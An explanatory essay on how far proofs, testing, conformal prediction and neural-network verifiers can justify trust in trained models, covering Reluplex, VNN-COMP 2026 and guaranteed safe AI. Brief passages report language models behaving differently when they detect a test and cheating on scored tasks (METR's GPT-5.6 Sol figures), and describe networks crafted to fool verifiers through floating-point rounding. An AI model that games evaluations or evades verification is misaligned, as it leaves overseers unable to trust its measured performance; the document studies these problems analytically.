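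Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to real networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the procedure in a network's weights. They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick out the largest of a few whole numbers. With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ or about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. The networks appeared to work by giving most weight to the largest number and copying it to the output. Researchers can use this to write a proof that is shorter than trying every input. They calculate from the weights how strongly the network favours larger numbers, allow for the worst effect the rest of the network could have, and derive a minimum accuracy.

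Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies and compared their length with the accuracy they could guarantee. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more faithful understanding gave better guarantees. The main obstacle was what they call structureless error, the many small deviations from the tidy procedure in a trained network that have no pattern a proof could summarise. A short proof has to assume they all combine in the worst possible way, and these worst cases multiply with each further stage of the calculation.

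Later work has extended the method to other small problems. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) studied networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects. The 120 possible rearrangements form 14,400 pairs. They used their explanation of how the networks do this to prove at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained. For the rest, either the explanation was incomplete or the worst-case allowances were too generous.

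These proofs are the closest anyone has come to proving a trained network correct in the way long multiplication has been proved correct. But they cover only tiny networks, and a guarantee of 95 per cent accuracy doesn't by itself show that a particular answer is right. They also need an exact statement of what the network should compute, such as "the largest of four numbers". Nobody has such a statement for a good answer to a question in English, so even if we completely understood a language model's weights, we still wouldn't know exactly what to prove.

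## What testing can establish

Nobody can yet write proofs like these for the networks people use, so the case for trusting a large network rests mostly on its record. Some philosophers think a good record can be enough. They hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process. Alvin Goldman set out the best-known version of this view, called *reliabilism*, in 1979.

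### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply Goldman's idea to computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to survey. They argue that a researcher can be justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, meaning that its results are trustworthy most of the time. Goldman used the example of an espresso machine. A good cup from an unreliable machine is luck, but if the machine is reliable, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too.

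Goldman didn't require people to show that the process they rely on is reliable. Durán and Formanek think that scientists do have to give reasons for this, and they name four sources of such reasons:

- verification and validation, which here mean checking that the program solves its equations correctly and comparing its results with measurements
- robustness analysis, which means building several different models of the same thing to see whether they all give the same result
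- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a weak source on its own, because it can be idiosyncratic. They consider verification and validation a stronger source, because they depend on mathematics. Each source must itself be reliable, so researchers also need reasons to trust it. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

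*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the view to machine learning and sorts the indicators of reliability into three types. Some concern technical performance, such as accuracy, error rates and how developers collected their data. Others concern scientific practice, such as whether the system's categories fit established theories. The rest are social, such as debates among researchers and attempts to replicate results.

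This differs from counting successes because Durán is interested in how a system tends to perform over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up. A flawed Pentium that had never looked up one of the missing table entries had a perfect record, but it would have failed the first time it did.

His main example is a network that Wu and Zhang developed in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, about 730 of which showed people wanted for or convicted of crimes. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure. Durán takes this to mean that it was right about 95 per cent of the time, but the score is actually the chance that the network would rate a random criminal's photograph as more criminal than a random non-criminal's. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy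 fell to 48 per cent, so the original network had apparently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

Durán denies that this justified anyone in believing that a particular person was a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network used only facial features such as the curve of the mouth. He says no level of accuracy would change this. That is hard to reconcile with reliabilism, because a network that correctly picked out criminals in any population would be reliable by his own definition.

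An easier objection is that the test was poor evidence of any such ability. The difference between the two sets of photographs might have had nothing to do with crime, and the proportion of criminals was unrealistic. Suppose the network correctly classifies 95 per cent of criminals and 95 per cent of everyone else, and that one person in 100 is a criminal. Among 10,000 people, it would flag 95 criminals and 495 others, so about five in six of those flagged would be innocent.

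Durán and Formanek don't claim that a good record is enough, because their list also includes verification. Durán also says that people trust microscopes partly because their makers applied the laws of optics, which is a reason to think the method works, not a count of successes. But people usually can't verify the function a trained model has learned, so they have to rely mostly on testing and expert judgement.

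### Rare but serious errors

Paul Humphreys objected in a 2020 talk that it matters how bad a system's errors are as well as how often they happen. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, illustrates this with face recognition in criminal investigations. Suppose a program with an excellent record of identifying suspects identifies an innocent person. The mistake hardly changes the program's error rate, but Humphreys thinks it can be reason enough to stop regarding the program as reliable. He calls such mistakes "statistically insignificant but serious errors".

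Durán gives the real example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software tried to store a 64-bit number as a 16-bit integer, and the number was too large to fit. The code came from Ariane 4, where it had always worked, but Ariane 5 flew differently. The software was still reliable by a simple count of its successes.

Durán replies that the right response depends on the cause of the error. If it was a random fault, users needn't change their view of the system. They can check whether it was random by running the system again, because the same serious error is very unlikely to happen twice by chance. If conditions have changed, as when people start wearing surgical masks and a face recognition program misidentifies them, users should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or somebody adapts the program. If users were relying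 on the wrong indicator, such as Wu and Zhang's accuracy figure, they should switch to a better one when it is available.

Sometimes an indicator is missing. A program for assessing patients' use of prescription drugs wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán thinks the doctors should have checked her medical history, and that this kind of scrutiny can take precedence over the other indicators.

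He concedes that these conditions probably don't cover every case, and says that Humphreys's problem affects every theory of why people should believe algorithms, not just reliabilism. Most of his replies concern what to do after a serious error, when the harm may already have happened. A reviewer pointed out to him that a system can't always be run again, as with the Ariane launch.

Part of Humphreys's objection seems to be about how much harm an error does. One wrong answer in a million may be acceptable in a spelling checker but not in a program that helps send people to prison. A reliabilist can allow for this by requiring a lower error rate where mistakes do more harm.

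But a single error can also reveal something about how a system works. Once engineers had traced Thomas Nicely's wrong division to the Pentium's table, they could work out which other divisions were at risk and keep trusting the rest. When a trained model makes a bizarre mistake, its developers usually can't tell which other answers are affected.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system gives a wrong answer with probability *p* each time, independently of its other answers. The chance that it passes *n* tests without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean record is unlikely if *p* is large, so we can rule out values of *p* above some limit. Statisticians often set the limit at the value of *p* that gives a clean record a 5 per cent chance, so that (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so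 the limit is about 3/*n*.

A system that has passed 1,000 tests without an error has an error rate of at most about 3 in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence. This means that if the rate were higher, fewer than 5 per cent of such sets of 1,000 tests would be free of errors. It doesn't mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below 3 in 1,000. Lowering the bound by a factor of ten takes ten times as many tests, again without an error.

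Suppose Duede and Davey's imaginary graph-classifying network classified 100,000 test graphs without a mistake. Its error rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. Appel and Haken's proof needs all 1,834 of its graphs to be classified correctly, and at that error rate the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − (1 − 0.00003)¹⁸³⁴, or about 5 per cent. To reduce this chance to one in a thousand, the network would have to classify about 5.5 million test graphs without a mistake.

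The figure of 5 per cent is pessimistic, because it uses the highest error rate that the tests allow. Someone who started out thinking that every error rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely would, after 100,000 successes, put the chance of a mistake at about 1.8 per cent. (After *n* successes, the chance of at least one mistake in *m* new cases is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).)

Both calculations assume that the new graphs and the test graphs were drawn at random from the same population. But Appel and Haken chose the configurations their argument needed, and those could be unusually hard to classify. Only a proof that covers every input would avoid this problem completely.

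### A billion hours without a failure

Some systems must be more reliable than any practical amount of testing could show. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) quotes a requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years, this still allows about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure from a single critical system. The requirement officially excluded software faults, which Littlewood and Strigini thought unreasonable.

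By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years, to show that a system met this requirement. Testing many copies at once doesn't shorten the time enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

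Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could fix faults as they found them and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to less than 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required level. But the last of these would cause a failure only about once in 100 trillion inputs, so finding it at ten inputs a second would also take about 340,000 years.

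Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to first find the faults that cause frequent failures, which leaves the faults that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

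A fix can also introduce a new fault, and testing can rule this out only if the repaired program is run for a long time. This is a particular problem for trained models, because retraining a model to correct one mistake may change many of its weights, so the old version's record is weaker evidence about the new one.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini said that their earlier basic message was still valid. They said that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing is practical, and denied having set a fixed one. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the testing equipment works properly and whether the method for deciding which answers are right can be trusted. The same doubts apply to language models, because a company can put a huge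 number of questions to a model, but a person or a program still has to mark the answers.

Littlewood and Strigini also distinguish between evidence that a program rarely fails and evidence that it may be perfect. Testing can provide an estimate of how often it fails. Good programming practice and proofs are better evidence that it contains no faults, but they don't by themselves provide a failure rate.

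Aviation certification has relied largely on good practice. Littlewood and Strigini summed up the software standard DO-178B as requiring a very low probability of failure, accepting that nobody can prove this in practice, and then adopting some other, insufficient method. Some people called this summary a caricature. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but includes the caveat that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

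### When the test differs from the use

All these calculations assume that the test cases are a fair sample of the cases that matter, that the marking is correct, and that the system treats a test like any other input. These assumptions can fail for any software, but they are especially doubtful for trained models.

Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability is always relative to a particular environment. A trained model may be very sensitive to a change of environment, because it can depend on any pattern that happened to work in its training data. Durán mentions a network that distinguished huskies from wolves by irrelevant features such as snow. Such a network could do well on test photographs in which only the wolves are in snow, and then call a husky in snow a wolf.

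An earlier version of Durán's chapter, *Beyond transparency* (2025), gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments for cancer patients. It reportedly did well in the United States, although some claims about it seem to have been exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched those of local doctors. A Danish hospital could not have predicted this disagreement from the American results, though the disagreement doesn't prove that Watson's recommendations were wrong.

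A model may also have seen the test questions during training. The model with three weights got all three of its training examples right, but it is right for only about 2 per cent of all pairs of two-digit numbers. Somebody who tested it only on 10 × 20 would think it could multiply. Language models learn from so much text that it can be hard to tell which published test questions were in it.

Both this problem and faulty marking affected SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects. Each task requires a change to a program, and automatic tests decide whether the change works. OpenAI published an audit in February 2026 and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of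 the tasks in training. It also examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

Remembering a solution raises a model's score, while a flawed test lowers it. Flawed tests may be less common in the other 362 tasks, since OpenAI audited the ones that models often failed. But even if the other tasks had no flaws, the tests for about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16 per cent, could still mark a correct solution as wrong. A difference of a few points between two good models may therefore be weak evidence of which is better at programming.

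Unlike a pocket calculator, a language model may also behave differently when somebody is testing it, because the text of a test may contain clues that it is a test, and the model's output can depend on them. A model may also get credit without doing the task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR's June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depend on how it scores runs in which the model cheated, and METR does not consider the figures robust. Suppose, for example, that a model completes 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 50 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 62.5 per cent if the testers leave out the runs with cheating.

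More tests of the same kind would not fix any of these problems, just as repeating a wrong procedure does not correct its answer. For example, a million questions that the model has already seen are no better than a thousand as evidence of how it will do on new ones.

### Conformal prediction

Testers can also use a model's past errors to put a margin of error around each new answer. One general method, *conformal prediction*, doesn't require knowing how the model works.

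Suppose a multiplication network's answers are usually close but often not exact. We give it 99 new problems whose answers we know, and list the sizes of its errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 12, we report every later answer as a range from 12 below the network's output to 12 above it. For 17 × 24, the network returns 418, so the range is 406 to 430, which includes the correct answer, 408.

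If the next problem comes from the same source as the first 99, its error is equally likely to take any place when all 100 errors are ranked. It therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the original 99 errors, in which case the range will contain the right answer. In general, with *n* test problems and an acceptable failure rate *α*, we rank the errors from smallest to largest and use the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. For a classifier, the method gives a set of possible labels, such as "husky or wolf", instead of a range.

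The 90 per cent guarantee is a mathematical theorem that holds even for a very inaccurate network, though the network's ranges will be very wide. The theorem assumes that new problems come from the same source as the test problems, and whether they do is an empirical question.

The guarantee is also only an average. Suppose nine problems in ten have two-digit factors and the rest have five-digit factors. The ranges could contain the right answer to every two-digit problem and no five-digit problem, and the overall figure would still be 90 per cent. Someone with a five-digit problem would be wrong to have 90 per cent confidence in the range. Testers can calculate separate margins for the two groups, but they have to think of the groups in advance and find enough test problems for each. Even then, the guarantee applies to groups of problems and doesn't establish whether the range for a particular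 problem, such as 17 × 24, contains the product.

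## Proving properties of a neural network

Conformal prediction's guarantee holds only on average, but for some networks people can prove a bound that holds for every input in a region. The model with three weights is an easy case. Its answer differs from the product by (*a* − 10)(*b* − 10), so if *a* and *b* are both between 9 and 11, the answer is off by at most 1. The bound covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, more than anyone could test.

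For larger networks, a program called a *verifier* searches for the proof. It takes a network, a region of inputs and a limit on the output. It may prove that the output stays within the limit for every input in the region, find a *counterexample* (an input in the region whose output breaks the limit), or run out of time. A verifier is *sound* if everything it reports as proved is true, and *complete* if it can prove every true claim of this kind.

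### A proof by cases

Many networks consist largely of *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs, which compute max(0, *z*). A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Here is a network with one input and two ReLUs:

*y* = max(0, 2*x* − 1) + max(0, 1 − *x*)

Is *y* always above 0.45 when *x* is between 0.4 and 0.6? At *x* = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, *y* is 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6. These are all above 0.45, but we haven't checked the values of *x* in between.

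The simplest method of proof is interval arithmetic, which works out the lowest and highest value that each part of the network could have. Since 2*x* − 1 is between −0.2 and 0.2, the first ReLU outputs something between 0 and 0.2. The second outputs something between 0.4 and 0.6. So *y* is between 0.4 and 0.8, which doesn't settle the question. The lower bound is too low because the method adds the two lowest values, 0 and 0.4, although no single *x* produces both. The second ReLU outputs 0.4 only when *x* = 0.6, and then the first outputs 0.2.

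We can do better by splitting the problem according to whether the first ReLU is active. If *x* is at most 0.5, the first ReLU outputs 0, so *y* = 1 − *x*. If *x* is at least 0.5, *y* = (2*x* − 1) + (1 − *x*) = *x*. In both cases, *y* is between 0.5 and 0.6, which proves the claim.

The second ReLU didn't need splitting, because 1 − *x* is positive throughout the region. But if a network has *n* ReLUs that could each be active or inactive, there may be 2ⁿ combinations to check. For 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

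### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is *NP-complete*, so there is probably no fast method that works for every network. Such a method would also solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, such as deciding whether a logical formula can be true. ReLUs can imitate logic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then 1 − max(0, 1 − *a* − *b*) is 1 when *a* or *b* is true and 0 when neither is. Logical formulas can therefore be turned into networks, and a fast way to check whether a network's output can reach a given value would also be a fast way to check whether a formula can be true.

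NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, and real networks may be easier to verify. The Reluplex program looks for a counterexample while temporarily allowing some ReLUs to have the wrong output. It repairs these one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing it several times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough for the program to determine whether each of the others was active.

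Researchers tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The system's engineers had replaced a table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLUs, while earlier special-purpose verifiers had handled only 10 to 20 units in one layer. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but this couldn't rule out a bad output between the tested inputs. In just under eight hours, Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in a certain range of situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Proving another property took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on four more.

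### Lines instead of intervals

Newer verifiers often avoid splitting by using sloping lines as bounds. For any *z*, max(0, *z*) is at least *z*/2. Applying this to the first ReLU in the example gives *y* ≥ (2*x* − 1)/2 + (1 − *x*) = 0.5. The *x* cancels out, which proves the claim in one step. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower bound, but most are less useful here. For example, a slope of 0 gives *y* ≥ 1 − *x*, which can be as low as 0.4.

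The verifier therefore has to search for good slopes by making small adjustments, much as a training program does with weights. If the best bound it finds is still too loose, it splits one ReLU and tries again on each half. One successful bound can settle a vast number of combinations. This approach, running on graphics processors, produced the best results in the latest international competition for verifiers (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

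### The 2026 competition

Eleven teams took part, compared with the eight that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported for the previous year. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with its own time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied a lot between types of problem:

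| Network | Weights | Property | Time per problem | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Advice suits the situation | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Label stays the same for similar sentences | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label survives tiny changes to every pixel | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
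| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Label survives small changes to the image | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives changes to one pixel or more | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

Problems that took Reluplex hours now often take a few seconds, though on different hardware. The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. VGGNet16 is about 2,000 times the size of the small transformers, but some of its problems allowed only one pixel to change, which leaves far fewer ReLUs undecided. The transformers also contain functions that are harder to bound than ReLUs. Even VGGNet16 is far smaller than language models with hundreds of billions of weights.

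The 94 per cent also depends on which problems people submitted. Submitters removed some problems that were too easy, and had to keep the total running time of the rest under a limit. One submitter had previously tried α,β-CROWN on 60,000 image problems without selecting them by difficulty, allowing 1,000 seconds for each. It ran out of time on 5 per cent of them, although the networks had been trained in a way meant to make proofs possible.

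Second place went to Vibecheck, which solved 3,108 problems. Its developers created it in two months using the coding tool Claude Code.

### When a verifier is wrong

Verifiers can have bugs like any other program. The competition awarded 10 points for a correct result and deducted 150 for an incorrect one. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one result marked incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such results because a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. These counts include cases where a tool correctly reported a violation but failed to supply a valid counterexample, so not all of them were false proofs.

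A counterexample is easy to confirm by running the network on it. But the organisers accepted a claimed proof unless another tool produced a valid counterexample, so a false proof could go unnoticed. On the small transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems and got full marks, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. ACT may have been better at these problems, but their designers had already removed those with counterexamples that a standard search could find, and warned that the rest might not expose an unsound verifier. ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other problems.

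Some problems have answers known to their designers in advance. One set of 100 problems turns logical formulas into ReLU networks, and half of the formulas can be true and half can't. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, got 14 of them wrong. In another set, SoundnessBench, the designers planted counterexamples where the usual search methods would probably miss them. The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, and their own tool made its only recorded mistake on it. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to make verifiers output their proofs.

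### Randomised smoothing

For networks too large for these methods, *randomised smoothing* gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. We add random noise to many copies of an image, classify each copy, and take the most common label. A small change to the image only slightly changes the proportion of copies that get each label, because the noisy copies of the changed image are spread over much the same region as those of the original.

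If the noise is normally distributed, we can calculate how far the image can move without changing the label. Suppose the network labels a proportion *p* of the noisy copies "husky", and let *c* be the number that a standard normal variable falls below with probability *p*. In the worst case, all the copies with other labels lie in the direction in which the image moves. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the image moves a distance *d*, the proportion labelled "husky" then falls to the probability that a standard normal variable is below *c* − *d*/*σ*. This stays above half as long as *d* is less than *cσ*. For *p* = 0.9, *c* is about 1.28, so if *σ* is 0.25, the label can't change within a distance of 0.32.

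Here, distance means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with each colour value running from 0 to 1. Changing every value by 1/255 moves a small image with 3,072 values a distance of 0.22, which the guarantee covers. The same change moves a VGGNet16 image, which has 150,528 values, a distance of 1.52, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

We can only estimate *p*. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the label "husky", the 3/*n* rule from testing puts *p* at 0.997 or more with 95 per cent confidence, which gives a distance of about 0.69. The rule is more reliable here than in ordinary testing, because we generate the noise ourselves and so know that the sample is fair. But each answer now takes 1,000 runs, and the guarantee applies to the majority label, not the label that the original network gives the image. The network also has to recognise noisy images well.

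Two tools in the competition, NNV and n2v, offered a different probabilistic method based on conformal prediction. It works better on large networks, but it too lacks the certainty of a proof.

### Proofs about real numbers

Most verifiers prove things about a network whose weights and outputs are exact real numbers, but the network people use runs in floating-point arithmetic. The proof that *y* is at least 0.5 applies to the exact formula, and rounding on a real chip could make *y* very slightly less than 0.5 for some *x*. The claim that *y* is above 0.45 would still hold, and people can often allow for ordinary rounding by proving a slightly stronger bound than they need.

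Such a margin doesn't help if someone designs a network to exploit rounding. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, note that 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, which has too few digits to store 2²⁴ + 1. Suppose we subtract 1 − (2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴) from the output of the example network. In exact arithmetic, this subtracts 0, so the proof still holds. On a 32-bit chip that does the additions in that order, it subtracts 1, and *y* falls to between −0.5 and −0.4.

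Szász and colleagues built networks on this principle that behaved normally in one environment and differently in another, depending on the precision or the order of operations. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Verifying in exact arithmetic wouldn't have helped, because the verifiers would still have checked the wrong network. An earlier paper, *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), found inputs that showed two verifiers to be unsound, but Szász and colleagues say its method works only when the verifier and the running network use different precision.

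Fetzer's distinction between a program and a running machine therefore creates a practical problem. The proof would have to cover the number format and every order in which the chip might add numbers, and Szász and colleagues argue that this takes much more computation. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits after the point, as a possible alternative because its rounding errors can be bounded. The chip and its software would still be part of the trusted base, as they are for any verified program.

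Rounding also affects how people judge verifiers. Until 2026, the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the specification only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could produce a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. Now only a counterexample that satisfies the exact conditions can overrule a proof. An input very close to the limit may still be a counterexample with one version of the software that the organisers use to run the network and not with another.

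### What nobody can specify

A hospital that uses a network to find tumours would like a proof that the network outputs "tumour" exactly when the scan shows one. Nobody can state that as a formal property, because there is no mathematical definition of which arrangements of pixels show a tumour. Nor is there one of which answers from a language model are true. So people usually choose an image and prove that its label is stable, meaning that no change of, say, up to 1/255 in each colour value alters it. If the original label was wrong, the proof shows that the network makes the same mistake on all the similar images.

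The two small transformers in the competition label only about 60 and 62 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. Training a network to be more stable can also make it less accurate. Of two image classifiers with the same design, one trained to be stable under changes of up to 2/255 labelled 84 per cent of images correctly, and one trained for changes of up to 8/255 labelled 57 per cent correctly. The verifier could prove that a correct label was stable for 66 per cent of images with the first classifier and 35 per cent with the second.

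The regions can be extremely small. In one set of problems, the task is to determine whether a robot's camera would still recognise an object if it moved by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof is a reason not to worry about vibration on that scale, but it doesn't show what would happen if the lighting changed.

Language is harder still, since it isn't obvious what counts as a small change to a sentence. One task in the set of sentence classifiers is to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. The designers rephrased each sentence in several ways and used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. They then checked whether the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the smallest box containing those lists. It did for only 418 of the 1,080 boxes. But a box may contain points that match no sentence, and another rephrasing may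 fall outside it. The proofs also cover only the small classifier, not the language model that produces the numbers.

Proofs are more informative when the subject already has exact rules. One set of networks predicts settings for an electricity grid, and the verifier checks that the predictions don't violate limits on power and voltage by more than a stated amount. But engineers may still get a specification wrong. One property for ACAS Xu was that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples in 35 networks. People later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the fault was in the specification.

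### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes that developers aim for guarantees about much more capable systems. This would require a mathematical model of how a system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that can prove the system meets the specification according to the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that standards for AI systems should be at least as strict as the high standards critical infrastructure has to meet, because AI systems may soon be at least as important to safety. They argue that above a certain level of risk or capability, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety. They think systems that meet this requirement could plausibly remain competitive with AI that has no guarantees.

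One difficulty, which Barwise saw for ordinary programs, is modelling the surroundings and the users. The effects of a general-purpose assistant depend on what millions of people do with its answers, and nobody has a mathematical model of that. A specification such as "causes no serious harm" is also at least as hard to formalise as "shows a tumour". The networks behind these assistants are also thousands of times larger than any in the competition.

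A supporter can reply that the proposal asks for high confidence, not certainty, so an imperfect model can be good enough, as it is when engineers design bridges. The specification also doesn't have to define good behaviour in general if it can rule out particular disasters, such as an overloaded power line. This reply is convincing for power lines, because engineers have good models of them, but much weaker for a system that gives advice or writes software for strangers.

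Some of the problems in the 2026 competition are small versions of this design. One set combines a controller with a model of the thing it controls and a network that marks some states as safe. The verifier has to prove that no state marked safe breaks the safety rules, and that a system in such a state always moves to another state marked safe. A system that starts in one of these states will therefore stay among them, as with a loop invariant. Three tools solved all 12 problems, finding six proofs and six counterexamples, but each system's state could be described with only two to six numbers.

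Another set of problems concerns the stability of a drone that moves in two dimensions, and two tools solved all 80 of them. To make the problems manageable, the designers replaced the equations for the drone's motion with a small network trained to approximate them. A proof that the controller keeps this approximation stable applies to a real drone only as far as the approximation is accurate, and checking that requires measuring how a real drone moves.

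## Checking an answer without trusting its source

A verifier for neural networks proves something about every input in a region, but a person with one question only needs to know whether one answer is right. Sometimes she can check it without relying on the procedure that produced it or the source's track record. In 1903, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole announced that 2⁶⁷ − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. These factors were very hard to find by hand, but anyone can multiply them on paper. If the product matches, they are factors, whether they came from Cole, a neural network or a lucky guess. The multiplication doesn't show that they are prime, so confirming a complete factorisation would require checking that too.

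Factors are easy to check on their own. For many other questions, the source has to supply a *certificate*, which is extra output that lets someone confirm the answer without trusting the source. A *checker* is a small program that accepts or rejects an answer together with its certificate. Like a verifier, it is sound if it never accepts a false answer. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares checking a certificate to reading a proof in a book, because the reader never has to ask the author anything.

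### A colouring or an odd cycle

McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) argue in *Certifying Algorithms* that programs for complex tasks should always supply certificates. One of their examples uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. The task is to decide whether every point can be coloured red or blue so that each line joins a red point to a blue one.

An ordinary program only answers yes or no. A certifying program that answers yes also outputs the colouring, and the checker goes through the lines one by one to confirm that each joins points of different colours. If it answers no, it outputs an odd cycle, a closed route along an odd number of lines. Two colours can't work on such a route because they have to alternate along it. In a ring of five points they would go red, blue, red, blue, red, but the fifth point is joined to the first, which is also red.

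To find such a cycle, the program colours one point red, its neighbours blue, their uncoloured neighbours red, and so on, recording which neighbour each point got its colour from. If a line joins two points of the same colour, the program follows the trails back from both points until they meet. Because the two points have the same colour, the trails' lengths are either both even or both odd, so their total is even. Adding the line between the points makes an odd cycle.

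The user has to understand why an odd cycle rules out a two-colouring, but she doesn't need to know that every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd cycle. That theorem matters to the programmer because it means a correct program can always find a certificate.

With four colours, a colouring still certifies that a graph can be coloured, so Duede and Davey's imaginary network wouldn't have needed a record if it had output its colourings. But no known kind of short certificate works for every graph that can't be coloured with four colours.

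### The planarity bug

McConnell and colleagues trace their interest in certificates to a mistake in LEDA, a library of programs for graphs and geometry. In 1991, its developers added a program to determine whether a graph can be drawn without any lines crossing. Two years later, a researcher sent them a graph that the program had classified as impossible to draw this way, along with a drawing of it. The drawing showed at once that the program was wrong, though the developers needed several days to find the bug. They had made an error in coding a correct published algorithm. They later made the program output a certificate for "no" answers as well as "yes" answers.

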